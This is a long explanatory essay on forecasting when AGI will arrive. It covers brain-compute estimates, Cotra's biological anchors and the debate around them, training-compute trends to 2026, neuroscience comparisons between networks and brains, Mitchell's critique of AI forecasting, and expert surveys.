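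The brain's intelligence probably doesn't depend on all this detail. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, and a neuron may likewise be hard to simulate without doing that much useful computing. A good test, proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues, is to try to teach a real neuron something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a neuron could learn this. If one did, estimates of the brain's computing power would have to rise a lot.

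### Estimates that avoid counting synapses

Carlsmith calls the synapse calculation the mechanistic method. He also considered three others, which he calls the functional, limit and communication methods.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

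1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When processing chess moves, Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that computing power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess.

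The chess comparison is weak evidence, since nobody knows what share of the brain a grandmaster uses to play. The retina is better evidence, but it may not be typical of the brain, and edge detection may be only part of what the retina does. Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight for reasons like these.

The limit method is based on Landauer's principle in physics, according to which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this kind of limit suggests, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

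The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimated that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time by this measure. Renting that much capacity would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. Carlsmith mentions this method but did not vet it.

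### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within about a decade of 1998, and machines costing around $1,000 to reach the same level in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 1999 from a higher estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he got by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the brain's power by 2020 and that the first AI of human intelligence or better would follow by 2030.

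They were right about hardware. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and by 2022 a $1,600 graphics card for video games could do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But speed alone didn't make computers intelligent. Kurzweil had argued that software would take longer because researchers could develop it only once they had fast enough machines. Deep learning is a good example, since many of its main ideas were decades old when graphics chips made them practical.

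Moravec had also argued that computing power sets the pace of AI research. In an exchange published alongside his paper, Moravec and Hanson (1998), Robin Hanson said that if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, then firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed it up. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human". AI companies later did something close to what Hanson described. They spent far more than that on single systems, and progress did speed up.

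Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, counting computation in the neurons' branches, and argued that the singularity was nowhere near. His figure is about 50,000 times Kurzweil's. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware would reach Dettmers's figure 31 years after Kurzweil's. So even very large disagreements about the brain's computing power shift a hardware forecast by decades, not centuries, as long as the growth continues.

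The more serious problem is that these forecasts count the computing power needed to run an AI system, not to train one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a long draft report in 2020. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI would very probably be enough to bring this about, though the two aren't the same.

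Her model has three steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute (the total FLOP used to train a system) transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, and how much better methods would reduce the amount needed.
3. Calculate the probability, for each year, that the affordable amount is enough.

Nobody knew the answer to the first step, so Cotra used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The amounts below come from multiplying rounded versions of her inputs. Her own estimates range over many powers of ten on either side of these amounts.

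| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Network size, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 20% |
| Network size, medium horizon | The same network, learning from hours at a time | 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Network size, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
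| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these was right.

The lifetime estimate multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra gave it little weight. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had already used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and was far from transformative. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning.

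She put most of her probability on the network-size anchors. She assumed that a transformative system would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient. It would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and, judging from smaller networks, would need about as many training examples, give or take a factor of ten.

The amount of computation then depends on how long each example lasts. Cotra called this the horizon length, meaning how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For guessing the next word, this is about a second. For running a company it could be months. With a horizon of H seconds, training takes about

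10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × H = 3 × 10³⁰ × H FLOP.

A horizon of 30 seconds gives 10³², nine hours gives 10³⁵, and a year gives 10³⁸.

The genome anchor treats evolution as the training process and the genome as its result. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 million bytes. A network of that size is tiny by comparison, so it needs far fewer examples. But each example takes a long time, because feedback in evolution comes only as animals live, breed and die.

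For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that around 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems were alive at any moment, most of them tiny worms whose nervous systems do the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### From anchors to a date

Cotra projected trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected this to double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the budget to double every two years after that, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed about every two to three years. In her projections, the hardware and algorithm trends eventually level off.

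For 2050, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

- Twelve doublings make computation about 4,000 times cheaper, so a dollar buys 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- American GDP reaches about $50 trillion if it grows by 3% a year, so the budget is capped at $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10³² FLOP.
- If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, they make this worth 1,000 times as much, or 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP by the standards of 2020.

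This passes the short- and medium-horizon anchors and the genome anchor, which together with the lifetime anchor have 65% of the weight. It falls short of the long-horizon anchor by a factor of 500 and of the evolution anchor by a factor of 500,000. Cotra's median estimate, which allows for the wide uncertainty around each anchor, was about 2050. Her more aggressive assumptions gave about 2040 and her conservative ones about 2080.

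The choice of anchor affects the estimate far more than the neuroscience does. The computing requirement rises tenfold if the brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, but a thousandfold if the system has to learn from hours of experience instead of seconds. There was very little evidence about which horizon was right.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. One reason was that she had come to think AI might become transformative by automating AI research, which seemed possible with fairly short horizons. Other forecasters have since built models with the same structure. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates of forecasts based on computing trends were in the 2030s.

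### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called Cotra's approach "the trick that never works" in the title of a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs.

Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. Nobody could have predicted AGI by working out when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because they could do that long ago and power wasn't what was missing. He thought that whoever built AGI would use a method nobody had yet found, and that the amount of computation needed would depend on the method. The total computation used by evolution is even less informative, since evolution is a very wasteful way to search for designs.

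He expected AGI before 2050 and thought that better algorithms could make Cotra's anchors irrelevant long before anyone could afford the computing power they describe.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report is more useful for setting a bound than for finding the exact year. In his view, developers don't have to use computation the way a brain does. The high anchors assume that they train a very large network inefficiently, using existing methods. If that would eventually work, the date when somebody can afford it is roughly the latest that transformative AI should arrive, and a better method could only bring it forward.

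The energy comparison also overstates Yudkowsky's case. Training neural networks with more computation has made them more capable, and this has held as the computation grew by many powers of ten. Supplying a machine with more energy doesn't make it more capable, so forecasters have a better reason to extrapolate from computation than from energy.

Yudkowsky is right that none of the anchors identifies a particular year. Karnofsky's bound assumes that a big enough network, trained on enough examples of the right kind, would be transformative, and that developers could find those examples. Nothing in biology shows that these assumptions are true. Someone who thinks current methods lack an essential ingredient can reject the bound, though they would then need to explain why more computation has helped so much so far.

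### The anchors in 2026

The largest training runs appear to have used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Most companies keep their figures secret. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), supposes about 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0. He guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training he expects to begin in January 2027.

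Cotra's trends for price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is very close to the actual figure. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every three years, which would reduce it by a factor of four between 2020 and 2026. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of around 500 over six years.

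Efficiency is hard to measure, and other experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, so the computation needed to reach the same performance halved every 13 months.

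Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of what a large commercial training run uses, so they may have missed some of the progress. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret.

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence from inside a leading company in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said this figure includes the later stages of training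 as well as the first. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models could be exceptions. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as the final training run. But his statement makes it harder to forecast from the size of training runs alone.

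Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of these differences in score came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. None of Cotra's anchors measures how well developers carry out this stage.

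Comparing 2026 with the anchors requires counting the efficiency gains as extra computation. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is worth about 2 × 10²⁸ by 2020 standards if methods have become 44 times as efficient, and about 3 × 10²⁹ if they have become 500 times as efficient. Both figures are far above the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴, which developers had passed by the time of GPT-4 even without the efficiency gains. They are still a few hundred to a few thousand times below the short-horizon anchor, and further below the remaining anchors.

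If this effective computation keeps growing by a factor of between three and ten a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in about three to eight years and the medium-horizon anchor in about six to fourteen, or by around 2040. A shortage of chips, electricity or money could slow this growth, but it would have to slow greatly for these anchors to be centuries away.

Running a large model may already take about as much computing power as a brain uses. Nesov guesses that some of the Claude Opus models use about 450 billion weights for each word or word fragment they produce. At two operations per weight, producing 100 words or fragments a second would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for the brain. However, the model would have hundreds of times fewer active weights than a brain has synapses.

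### What it means to pass an anchor without AGI

Developers first used more training computation than the lifetime anchor several years ago, and people still disagree about whether any system is AGI. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that AGI arrives once somebody uses a human lifetime's worth of computation to train a system. It doesn't rule out the rest of Cotra's model, because she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight.

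It also doesn't show that the brain is far more powerful than Carlsmith thought, since artificial networks may learn less from each operation because they lack the biases that children inherit. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that a computer could match the brain's quantity of computation without matching its methods. But how long it will take to match those methods depends on algorithms, which have been improving faster than Cotra expected.

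The short- and medium-horizon anchors will provide a better test. If AGI arrives before developers reach them, Yudkowsky will have been right that the numbers from biology were irrelevant, and Cotra will have put most of her probability on estimates that were too high. If developers pass both and AI still can't do large parts of people's work, it probably lacked something other than computing power, and forecasts of many more decades will deserve more weight than they do now.

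## Experiments that compare artificial networks with brains

Matching the brain's amount of computation hasn't clearly produced AGI, so the brain's methods may matter more. If networks have independently learned to see or understand language the way the brain does, that would be some reason to expect them to acquire its other abilities too. Neuroscientists have looked for this resemblance by comparing how brains and networks respond to the same pictures or sentences.

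### Predicting neurons from a network

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, set the pattern for these experiments. They implanted electrodes in two macaque monkeys, at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex and 128 sites in V4. IT is the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects, and V4 is an earlier stage. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as faces, chairs and boats, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied in size, angle and position, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

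The comparison with a network has four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each site responds to each image.
2. Give the network the same image and record the activity of the units in one of its layers, a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ.
3. Using some of the images, find the weights for which w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b comes closest to the site's response.
4. Use those weights to predict the site's response to the remaining images.

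A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict the random part. Researchers therefore score a model by dividing the variation it predicts by the variation that repeats from one showing to the next. If 60% of a neuron's variation is repeatable and the model predicts 30% of the total, the score is 50%.

The network's top layer scored 48.5% in IT, nearly double the best earlier model's score. The layer below it matched V4 best, at 51.7%. Yamins and colleagues had chosen the network for how well it recognized objects and used brain data only to fit the weights in step 3. They had also tested thousands of simpler networks, and the ones that recognized objects better tended to predict the neurons better. An imaginary model that knew every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did, so the match didn't come only from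 both systems distinguishing categories such as faces and chairs.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues did the same with 43 language models and three sets of recordings. In two of them, people read passages or listened to five-minute stories in an MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In the third, people read sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. The score this time was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored close to 100% for the passages and sentences and 32% for the stories. Scores tended to rise with a model's skill at guessing the next word, but not with its skill at other language tasks.

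The figure of 100% is relative to the highest possible correlation, which was only 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the sentences, so it doesn't mean that GPT-2 explained everything the brain was doing. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings, and the rest was mostly noise or differences between people.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues show that the test is too easy when sentences from the same passage appear in both step 3 and step 4. When they held out whole topics, the raw scores of trained models on the passage recordings fell by half. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still scored about half as well as trained ones.

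Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is built for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that language models fit brain data because their training uncovers generally useful features of language. If so, the brain could use similar features without learning them by guessing the next word.

### Whether stronger models are more brain-like

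In 2014 it was reasonable to hope that AI would automatically become more like a brain as it improved. It did for several years, but then further improvements stopped making it more brain-like.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared how well networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) with how accurately they label photographs from the ImageNet collection. Predictions improved as accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half the variation in IT activity, and got worse as accuracy rose further. A 2023 network that labeled the photographs more accurately than people predicted IT activity no better than a small network from 2019.

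The likely reason is that the newer networks rely on different parts of an image than people do. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of a photograph that helped them recognize the object, then worked out which pixels most affected each network's answer. The overlap grew as networks became more accurate, but fell sharply among the most accurate ones, which relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people use, the networks predicted IT better, so the difference isn't inherent to neural networks.

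Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, ran a larger test, with more than 600 vision models and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They found a plateau rather than a decline. In its simplest form, the curve they fitted is

S = E − A × X^(−α)

where S is the score, X is the amount of training, and E, A and α are constants. As X grows, S approaches E but never passes it, and each doubling of X closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. More training images helped more than a larger network did. Designs that scored very differently after a little training ended up close together after a lot of it.

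Training a network directly on brain recordings raised the scores slightly further. In one typical case, the average correlation rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at labeling photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Using more recordings to fit the weights in step 3 made a much bigger difference. The score therefore depends heavily on how much data the neuroscientists have, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a network is halfway to being a brain.

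In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf report that as vision models were made larger and trained on more images, their answers kept becoming more like those of people and monkeys, even after their match with neural activity had leveled off.

The match between language models and the brain levels off too. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined eight models at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The match with the brain's language areas peaked after only 2 to 8 billion tokens, about when the models mastered grammar, but their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) finds that models with 3 billion weights predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, though models with 1 billion do worse.

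This plateau is less discouraging than it looks, because the brain's language areas don't do most of its reasoning. People who lose their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic or play chess. A model that gets better at reasoning might therefore become more like other parts of the brain without becoming more like the language areas. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same separation between language and reasoning, that language models copy only the brain's language abilities and lack its perception, memory and social judgment. By contrast, an online post titled *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* takes the same research as a sign that commercial AI is "profoundly brain-like", a claim that goes well beyond results about a few language areas.

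Some evidence suggests that the resemblance is useful. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while staying good at modeling text. These models did substantially worse on a set of more than 200 language tasks than matched models that were more brain-like. Features that help predict brain activity therefore also seem to help with language, though this doesn't show that models and brains use them in the same way.

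### What a good prediction can hide

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that a network's success at predicting brain activity isn't evidence that it works like a brain. They give the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands but has a circuit instead of gears.

They support this with an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch indicated the category. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patches and ignore the objects. The researchers then used a second common method to compare the network with recordings from monkeys' IT cortex, checking whether pairs of images that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other. For some arrangements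 of the patches, the network matched the monkeys as well as a network trained normally on ImageNet did, even though the monkeys were not using patches of pixels to recognize objects.

Real photographs have a milder form of the same problem. Cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network can learn to recognize them by their fur. When a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually label it "cat", while many networks label it "elephant". Because texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, a network that detects texture can still predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

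Bowers and colleagues also question how far the results generalize. When they wrote, the scores for inferior temporal cortex on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, were based on data from three monkeys. One network ranked in the top 10 on one test of early visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

In a reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos agree that researchers have exaggerated the resemblance but point out that networks change quickly and often overcome their limitations. In an example that Bowers and colleagues mention themselves, early networks and people got the same pictures wrong only slightly more often than chance would predict. Agreement improved in networks trained on far more data, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, though a large gap remained.

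Others complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model. The group does point to older psychological models, such as one in which people recognize objects as arrangements of simple solid shapes. These models explain some experiments on people well but can't take a photograph as input. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues accept that neural networks will be important in modeling vision but maintain that hype has led to many unjustified claims.

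Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument where AGI is concerned. Gokce and colleagues, whose research depends on these scores, also write that better prediction doesn't by itself establish a shared mechanism. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that when networks and brains have to solve the same problem, they end up with some of the same information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

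### What learning and thinking cost

The differences in data and energy use are easier to measure. Children are usually estimated to hear about two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word each. The training took about 31 million chip-hours, on chips that each draw up to 700 watts.

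| | Person | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Under 100 million by age 12 | About 11 trillion |
| Power while learning | 20 watts | About 11 million watts |
| Energy | 3.2 megawatt-hours by age 18 | About 22,000 megawatt-hours |

The model needed more than 100,000 times as many words as the child and about 7,000 times as much energy. (The energy figure counts only the chips, not cooling or other equipment.)

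Comparing word counts makes networks look worse at learning language itself than they are. The models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested had mostly mastered grammar after about 4 billion tokens, or 3 billion words. That is at least 30 times what a child hears, but far less than 100,000 times. Much of the remaining text teaches a model facts about law, chemistry and other subjects that a twelve-year-old hasn't learned.

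Children also learn from more than words. By one common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has therefore received about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes, roughly twice as much data as 15 trillion tokens of text. Most of it is repetitive, because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so nobody knows how much text it is equivalent to. Evolution has also given children a head start that networks don't get.

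At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 22,000 megawatt-hours costs about $2 million, which a large company can easily afford. Much bigger data centers now draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as ten million brains or more, but they serve enormous numbers of users at once. In 2025, Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. For a question that takes a person several minutes to answer, the machine may already use less energy than the brain, though long tasks with many steps use far more than a typical request.

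Inefficient learning could delay AGI mainly on tasks for which developers can't get enough examples. The internet supplied trillions of words, but there is no similar record of what people's hands feel when they fold laundry, or of how a particular office handles difficult customers. Someone who expects a long wait can reasonably argue that AI will struggle with such work until it learns from as few examples as people do. On the other hand, a trained model can be copied to many machines, so developers only have to pay for its training once.

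### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made the best case that analogies with human intelligence make AGI look closer than it is. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames overconfident forecasts on four fallacies:

1. **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** When a machine does something impressive, people call it a first step toward AGI. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.
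2. **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** People assume that whatever takes them effort must be difficult for a machine, and that whatever they do without thinking must be simple.
3. **Wishful mnemonics.** Researchers use words such as "learn" and "understand" for what programs do, and then believe them. Drew McDermott, who coined the term in 1976, suggested that a programmer tempted to call a routine "UNDERSTAND" should name it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything.
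4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell cites research suggesting that even abstract thought depends on the body, emotions and social life. She criticizes Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power for leaving all of this out.

The second fallacy concerns Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years. These skills therefore feel effortless to us, while reasoning is recent and only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". A forecaster who sees a computer win at chess and concludes that it can nearly do a cleaner's job is overlooking that the cleaner's job is harder for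 a computer than chess.

The third fallacy, the use of wishful mnemonics, applies to comparisons between artificial networks and brains. Mitchell notes that "neural network" is itself a wishful mnemonic, and a "brain alignment" score could easily become another.

Progress in AI has since weakened several of Mitchell's examples. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. One of her examples of the first fallacy was a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence, but GPT-3's direct successors are now among the most general AI systems. Her main example of something nobody knew how to give a machine was common sense. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 chose the sensible ending to everyday stories 95% of the time on a common-sense test called HellaSwag, about as often as people do. Mitchell could fairly answer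 that the test may measure something narrower than common sense.

Driverless cars are a mixed case. She was right that the predictions of millions of them by 2020 had failed, but by 2025 the company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without human drivers. Charades is also mixed, since AI can now interpret pictures and video but would need a body to act out a clue. Housekeeping robots are now her strongest example, as Moravec would have expected.

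The paradox has exceptions, however. Networks got good at recognizing objects in photographs, a perceptual task, years before they could write a decent essay. The supply of recorded examples may be a better predictor than evolutionary age of which skills are easy for AI, since photographs and text were plentiful and records of skilled movement were scarce.

Mitchell's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone's sense of how close AGI is, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away, and she gives no date of her own. People who can't tell which tasks are hard for machines will sometimes expect a long wait for something that is about to happen, as they did with conversation.

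### Birds and aircraft

Optimists respond to all these differences by pointing out that aircraft don't closely resemble birds either. Inventors who built machines with flapping wings mostly failed. The Wright brothers got the idea of twisting their wings from watching birds, but used propellers and a gasoline engine for thrust. Measuring how closely their 1903 airplane resembled a bird would not have helped anyone much in predicting how far it could fly.

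In *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Čevora (2019) attributes the similarities between networks and brains to engineers' design choices rather than to any deeper likeness, and questions whether copying biology helps AI to advance. In the vision experiments, for example, the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested kept getting better at recognizing objects while becoming worse models of the monkey brain.

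If resemblance isn't necessary, the brain experiments can't do much for either side. Suppose E is the finding that networks have stopped becoming more brain-like. By Bayes' rule,

odds of AGI soon, given E = earlier odds × (chance of E if AGI is soon ÷ chance of E if it isn't)

Engineers could reach AGI by a route unlike the brain's, so E is quite likely even if AGI is near. E is also likely if AGI is far off, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The same reasoning applies to a high brain score, because a network can get one and still be unable to do most jobs.

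The aircraft comparison has limits of its own. An airliner can't land on a branch, feed itself or lay eggs, and nobody minds, because passengers only want to get somewhere. AGI has to match people across nearly everything they do for a living, which is more like asking an aircraft to do whatever a bird does. The Wrights also had an equation for lift:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the area of the wing, V is the speed, k is a constant for air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. They measured C for many small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel, so they could calculate before building a design whether it would get off the ground. AI developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but nobody has an equation for how good a model must be at this to do a person's job.

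## What surveys of experts say

Nobody can calculate how good an AI model must be to do a person's job, so forecasters often ask people who build or study AI when they expect models to reach that level. Groups surveyed since 2012 have given years ranging from 2040 to 2164 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions and the respondents.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

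In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that there would be a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
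| People at conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| **All four** | **170** | **31%** | **2040** |

More than 40% of the replies came from the AGI conferences, and few people who thought AGI was centuries away would attend a conference on it. The most-cited researchers gave a date ten years later, though only 29 of them answered.

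The average date given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few respondents gave very distant dates. About 4% of respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%.

### Writing to everyone who publishes

AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI conferences, rather than choosing groups to survey. It asked some about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and others about FAOL (the same standard applied to every occupation).

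| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates are later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the standard is also much higher. A machine that did most jobs as well as a typical worker would meet their standard but fall well short of HLMI.

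The HLMI date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

Grace and colleagues also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 of these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the surveyed researchers changed their forecast for HLMI far more than their forecasts for the steps toward it, which suggests that the general excitement of 2023 had some influence on the HLMI date.

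*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, which included some of the people who had answered in 2016. New respondents gave dates similar to those from 2016. Returning respondents moved their combined date for a 50% chance from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. If anything, they had become more cautious shortly before progress became much more visible with GPT-3 in 2020.

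AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was still about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the estimate was 27 years, or about 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems.

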